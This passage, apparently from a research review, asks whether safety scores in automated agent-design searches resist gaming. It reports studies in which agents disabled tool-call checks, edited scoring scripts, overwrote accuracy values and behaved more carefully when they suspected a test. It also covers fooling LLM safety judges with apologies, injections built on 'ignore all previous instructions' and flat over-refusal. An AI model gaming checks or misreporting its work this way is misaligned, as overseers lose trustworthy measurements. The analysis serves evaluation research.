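A held-out test with the same two formats would give E the same scores. An attacker who adapts might not expose the problem either. They could work out the rule and add answer options to a harmful request, but E might then reply with only a single letter.

No published search has reported a scaffold exactly like E, but model training has produced something close to it. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent, built on Qwen-2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning on a mix of factual questions and harmful requests. They varied the reward for the harmful requests. The table gives the share of harmful answers on three test sets, the average helpfulness of the safe answers on a 1-to-4 scale, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

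| Reward on harmful requests | Harmful answers (%) | Helpfulness of safe answers | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained on factual questions only) | 32.4 / 36.3 / 87.3 | 2.55 / 2.24 / 2.88 | 54.9 |
| Safe or unsafe | 3.0 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 1.84 / 1.61 / 1.38 | 54.6 |
| Safety, helpfulness and safe search queries | 2.2 / 0.2 / 1.9 | 2.69 / 2.65 / 2.16 | 54.9 |

The agent trained on the plain safety label almost stopped giving harmful answers, and its TriviaQA score hardly changed. Zhan and colleagues say this reward encourages flat refusals. On the three harmful sets, the agent searched its offline copy of Wikipedia when handling 1% to 15% of requests, down from 63% to 73% without any safety reward. The third row shows that it could have been about as safe while still offering legal context or a safer alternative. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent also refused harmless requests,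 because the test sets contained only harmful requests and factual questions.

Measuring that requires harmless requests that look like the harmful ones, which over-refusal benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench supply. These would expose E, because its rule treats harmless and harmful open-ended questions alike. With a safety score that gave equal weight to harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, as Mukherjee and Tanjim's does, E would score about 0.50. If A helped with all the look-alikes, it would score (0.40 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.70 and would dominate E. The harmless requests have to resemble the harmful ones closely, however. A multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA would not expose E, because E answers every multiple-choice question.

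Researchers can also score safety and usefulness on the same task. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for GPT-4 in a simulated environment with tools. Two defences did equally well on safety, each cutting the rate of unsafe behaviour from 22.22% to 6.99%. But the agent's helpfulness score fell from 7.57 to 4.17 with one defence, and only to 7.28 with the other.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, build the link into the score itself. Their benchmark for office-style agents computes

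score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

where α and β add up to 1. Safety drops to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action, so good work can't make up for a violation, and an agent that refuses the work earns nothing for completion. The formula has a gap, though. Robustness is the share of failing tools that the agent later gets to work, and it equals 1 if no tool fails. An agent that does nothing encounters no failures, so it would score β instead of zero. *AgentBoundary* (2026) has one judge assess risky actions and another assess progress on the legitimate part of the task, both from the same record of the agent's run.

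An agent can also look safe because its tool calls fail. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, count a malformed tool call as safe because it never runs. They acknowledge that this can inflate the scores of weaker models. A scaffold that garbled its tool calls whenever a request was unusual would raise its safety score in the same way, and a matched harmless task would expose this fault too.

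### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

An LLM judge inflates the safety score when it passes a harmful reply and lowers it when it flags a harmless one. A search can raise the score by exploiting both kinds of mistake, favouring scaffolds whose wording happens to get better ratings from the judge.

A change in wording can raise a safety score. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of replies raised the share of harmful ones that a judge passed by up to 24 percentage points. When replies contained deliberate attacks on the judge, some judges passed every harmful one.

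A rough calculation shows how the smaller effect could affect a search. If a scaffold handles 40% of harmful requests safely, and a judge wrongly passes 10% of its harmful replies but makes no other mistakes, the measured safety score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46. If a change of style raises the judge's error rate to 34%, the score rises by 14 points to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.34 ≈ 0.60, although the agent still handles only 40% of the requests safely.

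The change of style can be trivial. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested how judges react to surface features of a reply and found, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), that an apology at the start could shift their preferences between replies by up to 98%. A scaffold can add an apology to every reply with one line of code. *Safer or Luckier?* also found that judges that agree more with people are not necessarily harder to sway. A judge that does well on a human-agreement check, like the one Nöther and colleagues ran for MaMa, may therefore still be unreliable when a search optimises against it.

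*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to harmful requests and concluded that the judges did little better than chance. The sample included only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and people rated 5,205 of them harmless. It therefore shows that false alarms are common among flagged replies, but not how often judges pass harmful replies in general. The study also found that on some kinds of request, the four judges nearly always agreed and were consistently wrong, so adding more judges would not reliably correct these errors.

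The same study shows how a search can accumulate a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N is an attack that makes many random changes to a prompt and keeps a reply that the judge flags as harmful. In one comparison of attacks, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. With thousands of attempts, the judge was bound to flag some harmless reply. A design search instead tests many scaffolds and keeps those whose replies the judge marks as safe, so it should accumulate mistakes in the agent's favour.

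Giving the judge more evidence may not help. Ye and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to find safety violations in records of agents' work. It was given the whole conversation, including every tool call, and the official grader's code. It missed 12 of the 27 violations (44%) that the benchmark's fixed rules had caught. The sample is small, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 63%. The judge had a record of every action, although Ye and colleagues present the result as a failure of grading without access to what the agent did. When also given the server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The rules succeeded because a program compared the details of each tool call with a list of forbidden actions, whereas the judge sometimes excused what the agent had done.

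Nobody seems to have measured how much of a design search's safety gain came from judge errors, so this route is an inference. A fairly simple test would be to have people label a few hundred replies from the starting and final scaffolds, without knowing which scaffold produced each reply. If the judge passed more harmful replies from the final scaffold, the search had favored scaffolds whose harmful replies the judge misses.

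### Fitting the known attacks

A scaffold can block an attack by recognising its wording, its format or some accidental feature of the test. Held-out tests by Yu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues showed that design searches have produced such scaffolds.

Some models react to an attack's wording even without help from a scaffold. Lin and colleagues took seven prompt injections that opened with a conspicuous order to ignore all previous instructions, and removed the order but kept the malicious request. Their method explores many ways an agent's run could unfold and reports the probability that it stays safe.

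| Model | With the opening order | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.68 |

All four models were less safe without the phrase, even though an attacker would include it to strengthen the attack. This comparison covers only seven cases. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to refuse when such phrases appear, and that without one the malicious text looks like ordinary tool output. A benchmark whose attacks all contain the phrase would overstate safety, and a search on that benchmark would favor agents with a filter for it.

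Some shortcuts are harder to spot. To test a reviewer that screens new scaffolds, Yu and colleagues designed shortcuts to plant in real ones. The obvious kind names particular test tasks or projects in the code. A subtler kind depends on a combination of file type and crash type that occurs only in the search tasks. The hardest to spot is a policy that sounds sensible but holds only for the search tasks. An equivalent for prompt injection might be a rule to distrust urgent messages, which would work perfectly if every attack in the benchmark sounded urgent. Yu and colleagues keep the logs of failed tasks from the reviewer because they found that a reviewer that sees a real failure can justify almost any edit that fixes it.

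A meta-agent with web access might look up the attacks instead of inferring them. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve harnesses, lists looking up benchmark answers online as one of the main forms of cheating its researchers guarded against. Another was evading the safeguard that blocked those lookups. These cases concern task scores, but many safety benchmarks are also public, and a meta-agent that found the attack texts could write a filter for each one.

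A scaffold can also fit the particular runs in which the program tested it. Lin and colleagues picked 16 prompts that all four models had handled safely in a single run with no randomness in the choice of words. With the models' normal settings, the best of the four averaged a safety score of only 0.88 on those prompts. Running each attack once can therefore miss unsafe behaviour that will eventually appear in use.

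### Behaving well only when a test is recognised

Safety tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as invented names, an improbably tempting password or a request that nobody would seriously make. If a model detects these clues and behaves more carefully, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in use. A held-out test doesn't solve this, because it is still recognisable as a test.

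A scaffold search can make an agent more likely to recognise safety tests, or more likely to act differently when it does, even though the search doesn't train the underlying model. For example, a scaffold might prompt the model to check whether a request could be a safety evaluation, or include code that refuses whenever an email address ends in "example.com". Either change could raise the safety score, and the search would keep it whether or not the meta-agent meant to cheat.

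Current models notice some tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports that the model voiced suspicion of being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control simulated robots, looked for such suspicion in hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible. Models suspected an evaluation in 19% of single-response episodes and in 6% of episodes where they repeatedly acted and received feedback. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, which can omit details, contained no sign of suspicion.

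Three open-weight models in that benchmark also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the unsafe rate was 24% in those episodes and 39% in the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a scaffold that made the model suspect a test in 90% of episodes instead of 10% would cut its measured unsafe rate from 37.5% to 25.5%, but the agent would be no safer for a user whose requests didn't look like tests.

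The difference may instead arise because blatantly dangerous tasks are probably easier both to recognise as tests and to refuse. *SayDo* concludes that suspicion of being tested does not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but it still carried out the hazardous instruction.

Experiments that manipulate a model's suspicion that it is being tested give mixed results, according to a review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A third changed the models' internal activity instead of their written reasoning, and the size and direction of the shift in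 safety-relevant behaviour varied by model.

Safety training can make models better at noticing tests. *The Evaluation Differential* describes training by OpenAI that reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, notes that a model that seems to detect a test may only be responding to the format of the prompt. Either way, the score used to select a scaffold depends on a cue that real requests may lack.

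There seems to be no published case of a design search raising a safety score by producing an agent that behaves more safely when it recognises a test. Researchers could look for one by rewriting the final test to resemble ordinary use and checking whether the evolved scaffold's advantage over the starting scaffold shrinks. Searching the model's reasoning for mentions of a test is easier but less reliable, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

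### Moving the harm to an unscored step

Besides giving a final answer, an agent calls tools, writes to memory and, in a team, sends messages to other agents. If the safety score covers only the answer, a scaffold can improve the score while the rest of the run becomes less safe.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents leak private data. The researchers ran 1,000 office scenarios on five models, once with a single agent and once with a team of a coordinator and a worker. The single agent disclosed data it should have withheld in 43.2% of its final answers, and the team did so in 27.2%. A search that scored only final answers would therefore rate the team 16 percentage points safer. But when the researchers also checked the agents' shared memory and the messages between them, the team leaked data in 68.9% of runs.

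El Yagoubi and colleagues report that checking only final answers misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the share of all runs in which the final answer was clean and an internal message or the memory was not. Among runs with a leak, checking only answers would miss about 61%. It is less clear how much harm these leaks do. The count includes any data passed to another agent that didn't strictly need it, which can't happen in a system with only one agent. Such a message may harm nobody unless the system logs it or an attacker reads it.

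The experiment also included a filter on the final answer, the sort of component a meta-agent might easily propose. In a set of scenarios without attacks, the filter cut leaks in the answer from 48% to 1%, but leaks in the internal channels stayed at 31%.

Harmful-request benchmarks have a similar weakness, because a model that refuses a request in chat may still act on it when given tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models 384 harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools such as bank transfers and patient records. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions. The last column gives the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

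| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Unsafe tool call (%) | Refused in chat, unsafe with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

How often a model refuses in chat is a poor guide to how it ranks on the safety of its actions. Qwen3 and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen3 made nearly twice as many unsafe tool calls. Command R looks safest largely because it rarely used its tools. It called one for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

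Some of the gap may come from the wording of the requests, since the version with tools also specified which tools to use. The models are also fairly small or old, but *Mind the GAP* (2026) found the same pattern in six frontier models. Even with system prompts that stressed safety, models refused in text but still attempted a forbidden call in 219 cases. The wording of the system prompt changed the safety of tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Design search can rewrite such prompts, so it could make tool calls safer, provided that the score covers them.

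Even a benchmark for agents can give credit for what an agent says rather than what it does. AgentHarm consists of harmful tasks that require several steps of tool use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes a refusal scorer for AgentHarm in which an LLM judge reads the text of the agent's messages. The scorer counts the whole run as refused if any message is a refusal, so an agent that declined once and then completed the task would count as having refused. A scaffold could exploit this by opening every run with an apology.

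A score that covers only the final result can miss rules broken along the way. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined customer-service runs with perfect outcome scores and found that many broke procedural rules. Most of the breaches it describes are minor, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. But an outcome score would also miss a skipped confirmation before a payment.

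The evidence on privacy and tool calls comes from hand-built systems, but a design search has hidden a fault by disabling the check for it. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a side experiment that used the search to try to stop a coding agent from inventing tool results, such as reporting that tests had passed when it had never run them. The scaffold recorded each real tool call with special markers. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the program detected a faked call. Each agent worked on three tasks and could score up to 2.0.

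After 150 rounds, the best honest agent had scored 1.67. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, because it had removed the code that wrote the markers. The model could still invent tool results, but the program could no longer detect them. The agent had instructions to leave the markers alone, and the researchers had hidden the checking code from it. They report that this kind of gaming was more common when the agent could read that code.

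The cheat worked because the scaffold produced the evidence used to grade it. Ye and colleagues avoid this in their benchmark. The servers that receive an agent's requests keep their own logs, and the benchmark inspects the files after the run. A search that can edit only the scaffold can't change those records.

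## Do safety scores resist gaming better than task scores?

Safety scores don't generally appear to be harder to game than task scores. Searches have gamed both kinds, and no published study seems to have set out to measure gaming of both in the same search. The closest evidence comes from secure coding, where most of the gain in each score disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. How easily a score can be gamed depends more on how researchers compute it, and on which tasks, than on whether they call it a safety score.

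Even if a safety score is hard to game, adding it may not keep a search from gaming its task score. A search could game either score without gaming the other.

### Reasons to expect more resistance

A program can check for some kinds of harm, for instance by running an exploit against generated code. But unit tests also check task performance by running code, so this advantage comes from execution and isn't specific to safety scores.

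A better argument for safety scores is that attackers can adapt. A search can update its safety test more easily than its task test, because a new attack needs only a check for whether the harm occurred, while a new task usually needs a known right answer or a working set of tests. HASTE updated its safety test every round.

Having two scores also makes some shortcuts costly, such as refusing every request, but only those that lower the other score.

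### Reasons to expect less

An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on most safety tests, even when the tests work as intended, but it completes almost no tasks. Agents can also score well on task benchmarks without doing the tasks, but usually because the benchmark is flawed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, directed coding agents to look for such flaws in 10 popular agent benchmarks. They found 219, and on most of the benchmarks their exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving a single task. Developers can fix these flaws, but safety tests will still reward inaction unless their scores also require useful work.

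A claim that an agent is safe is also broader than a claim that it does tasks well. An agent that solves 98% of a fair sample of tasks will probably solve about 98% of similar ones, and a user who meets a failure loses one piece of work. An agent that resists 98% of sampled attacks offers less assurance, because attackers choose their inputs. If each of 50 attacks has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and the attacker can then reuse any attack that worked.

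Researchers also rely on LLM judges more for safety than for coding or mathematics, and changes of style can sway those judges. But task scores can come from judges too, as in MaMa, which used a judge for both the quality of a team's work and its safety.

### What a perfect score on 100 prompts means

Serious failures are often rare, which makes a good safety score hard to verify. If an agent fails on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n randomly chosen prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

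p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 prompts, p is about 3%, so an agent with a perfect score could still mishandle about 300 of 10,000 similar requests. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

The 3% limit applies to an agent chosen before the test, and the winner of a search can have a higher failure rate. Suppose 200 candidates each have a true failure rate of 3%, with independent results. About 5% of them, nine or ten, will pass all 100 prompts. If the true rate were 8% for every candidate, there would still be about a 5% chance that at least one passed them all. The limit for a winner with a perfect score is therefore about 8%, until someone retests it on fresh prompts.

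The same arithmetic applies to a coding agent that passes all 100 tasks. But few users need one that fails less than once in a thousand tasks, whereas a single leaked password can do serious damage.

### Luck affects both scores equally

Now suppose the 200 candidates each handle 50% of requests correctly, again with 100 prompts per candidate. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 200 such scores is on average about 2.75 standard errors above the true rate, so the top-scoring candidate appears about 14 points better than it is. The calculation is the same whether a correct response means refusing a harmful request or solving an equation, so it gives no reason to trust one kind of score over the other.

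Real differences between candidates reduce the effect. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model the expected overstatement of the best candidate on a fresh set of questions as

κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where e is the measurement noise in each candidate's score, s is the spread of the true scores, and κ is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution (2.75 for 200). With e at 5 points, the overstatement is 14 points if the candidates are equally good, 10 if s is 5 points and 6 if s is 10 points.

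The experiments used task scores. Qwen2.5 models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking queries and solving mathematics problems, and a program kept each rewrite that scored higher. When the program used 16 questions to choose between rewrites, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

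The prompt optimiser GEPA had the same problem. When it started from programs that were already good and used 16 validation questions, the reported gains were 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. In the self-rewriting experiments, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

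### How searches game task scores

Shortcuts, as well as luck, can make a search's score misleading. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined 21 searches that had significantly improved a task score. They first gave the starting harness as much computation as the evolved one used, to see how much of the gain computation alone would produce. They then disabled the shortcuts that an AI auditor had found in the evolved harness, with a person reviewing the changes, and counted the resulting drop in score as overfitting. The rest of the gain is an upper limit on real improvement, because it includes the effect of any shortcuts the auditor missed.

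On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The averages for each benchmark, calculated from the published results, differ widely.

| Benchmark | Searches | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
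| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions included an option stating that another choice was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. This option was right every time, and all three search methods learned to pick it. A held-out test didn't reveal the problem because the new questions had the same pattern. With the smallest model, one evolved harness got all 53 held-out questions with this option right, but only 22 of the other 71.

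For ALFWorld, one search produced a 503-line program that never called the language model. It used fixed recipes and a table of likely object locations, and it completed every task used in the search. The evolved ALFWorld harnesses also did almost perfectly on new tasks, including types the researchers had withheld. The program completed the simulated chores, so whether it counts as gaming depends on the purpose of the search. It is a good controller for ALFWorld, but it doesn't improve a language-model agent.

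*Bad Genius* (2026) describes the same weakness of held-out tests on a question-answering benchmark. It proposes changing the test protocol as well as the tasks. If much of the gain then disappears, the harness depended on a feature of the benchmark.

In other searches, either a held-out test did catch the gaming of task scores or there was apparently no gaming. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), harnesses evolved on 45 command-line tasks changed the scores on 34 new ones by between −1.4 and +1.2 points. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* reports held-out gains of about 5 points for two of four models. That study supplied the answers and grading tests only after the agent had finished, and its scan of every evaluation run found no confirmed cases of cheating.

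### An audit of tampering with the harness

A search that can rewrite code may also change how a program measures or records its results. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) looked for such changes in the published runs of five systems. In one example, two lines in a longer edit replace the agent's accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

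They sort cases by where the problem occurs (running, evaluating, selecting, recording or passing on a candidate) and by which of seven obligations the edit violates. For instance, a record must match the result it describes, and every required test must be present. Neither the agent's intent nor any change in its score affects the classification.

The real edits had no reliable labels, so the researchers built a test to compare possible auditors. GPT-5.6 Sol inserted pairs of edits into recorded changes from three of the systems. Both edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one violated an obligation. Claude Opus 5 classified the edits most accurately, at 90.4%, but the researchers chose the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna for the real runs. Without being told where to look, Luna found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

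| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

HyperAgents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes its changes. ScientistOne, an automated research system, edits its working files rather than its own scaffold. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some problems introduced in the first ten iterations remained in the best agent after 80 to 100 iterations.

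These figures include problems other than inflated scores. Almost half of AFlow's findings concern provenance, such as attributing a result to the wrong version. False alarms also become more likely as a change includes more edits. If each harmless edit had an independent 6.3% chance of being flagged, a change with ten of them would produce at least one false finding 48% of the time. The false-alarm rate is probably lower in practice, because the harmless edits in the test resembled tampering more than ordinary edits do. However, Luna missed a quarter of the planted cases.

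The audit reports no tampering with safety metrics. This isn't evidence that safety metrics are harder to corrupt, because ADAS and AFlow, for example, scored only task success. The audit also covered only the systems' main runs, which would exclude the side experiment in which a Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed its own error markers.

### Both scores in one search

Yu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They ran code to score both function and security on the same coding tasks, then did so again on unfamiliar ones. The table covers the three methods that targeted both scores and combines the two benchmarks, for a total of 58 search tasks and 58 unfamiliar tasks. Each cell shows the tasks gained over the unevolved scaffold, first on the search tasks and then on the unfamiliar ones.

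| Method | Function | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +4 → +1 | +9 → +2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | +5 → −1 | +9 → +1 |
| Harmony Harness | +7 → +3 | +17 → +9 |
| Total | +16 → +3 | +35 → +12 |

The function score kept about a fifth of its gain and the security score about a third. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be chance, and most of the remaining security gain came from Harmony Harness. A shrinking gain can reflect luck instead of gaming, but it is still a useful warning sign. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found a much larger gap between public and held-out scores in runs that judges labelled as reward hacking.

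Yu and colleagues also describe a search that reached perfect scores through gaming. The meta-agent could read the grader's raw error output, and the program accepted any scaffold that didn't lower the functional pass rate. The search reported working, secure code on all 30 search tasks, up from 46.7% before evolution, but the logs showed that the code was not secure. The grader was unchanged, since the scoring files were protected throughout. When the researchers removed this protection in a separate test, the agent edited the scoring script and every score rose to 100%.

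### Does a safety score protect the task score?

The same experiments offer a small test of this second question, because Yu and colleagues ran Meta-Harness with and without a security objective. When it optimised function alone, its function score rose by 5 tasks on the search set and by 1 on the unfamiliar set. With security added, the gains were 4 and 1. The extra objective made no visible difference to how well the gain in function carried over to unfamiliar tasks, though the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

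Safety scores probably offer little protection against gaming, because they penalise a shortcut only if it makes the agent look less safe. Picking the telltale option in LiveMath would not affect an agent's replies to jailbreak prompts. Even in secure coding, a program that just looks up the expected outputs could pass the unit tests and contain nothing for the exploit to attack. A second score does help against shortcuts that sacrifice one quality for the other, such as deleting a vulnerable feature that the unit tests require.

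Gaming can also fall without any safety score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that rewrote an agent that improves code. The agent saw a public score while it worked, but the search ranked candidates by a private score from held-out data. The researchers later tested the agents on writing faster programs for graphics processors, a kind of task the search hadn't used. To measure reward hacking, they compared the speed-up in an isolated test, which the agent could see, with the speed-up inside a real training program. The reward hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one.

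That 24-point drop is barely larger than chance would explain, because with only 38 test cases the 95% margin of error is about 22 points. The agents also all came from one search. Srikanth and colleagues don't identify which rewrites caused the drop. One plausible cause is a reminder, added to every code-writing prompt, that a private test would decide the score.

The final agent also patched a scoring script that had crashed on every test case whenever any one of them failed. The paper treats this as a repair, but an agent that can repair a scoring script may also be able to exploit it.

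### The check matters more than the label

In these studies, changing the check had large effects on both safety and task scores. Moving from the search tasks to unfamiliar ones removed most of the gain in function and in security, and removing the protection from the scoring files raised both scores to 100%. Two other safety results also suggest that the check matters: fresh attacks helped in HASTE, and Ye and colleagues' fixed rules caught violations that a judge missed. Under similar execution-based checks, function and security scores showed little visible difference in resistance to gaming.

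Scoring agents by execution does not by itself prevent overfitting. ALFWorld's simulator checks whether the agent has completed each chore, yet most of the gain there came from overfitting. SWE-bench also scores by execution, but overfitting explained only 5% of the gain. A likely reason is that ALFWorld builds its tasks from a few templates, while SWE-bench takes them from varied software projects. A score is therefore more trustworthy if it comes from varied tasks that the search has not seen, and if the search can't alter the evidence used for scoring.

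Whether a score measures safety or task performance may still matter, because it affects which checks are possible. Unit tests can cover most of what a user wants from a sorting function, but no program can test whether an agent would ever help someone cause serious harm, so researchers use judges and samples of prompts instead. Someone who knows only that a number is a safety score therefore has good reason to trust it less than a typical coding score.

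This objection is persuasive for broad claims about safety, but mainly because of how the scores are checked. If readers already know how researchers computed a score, calling it a safety score mostly warns them that an agent may earn full marks by doing nothing. The direct comparison behind this conclusion covers only coding, with one known exploit or a limited set of attacks per task. For harmful requests, where safety is broader and harder to define, nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of score under equally strong checks.
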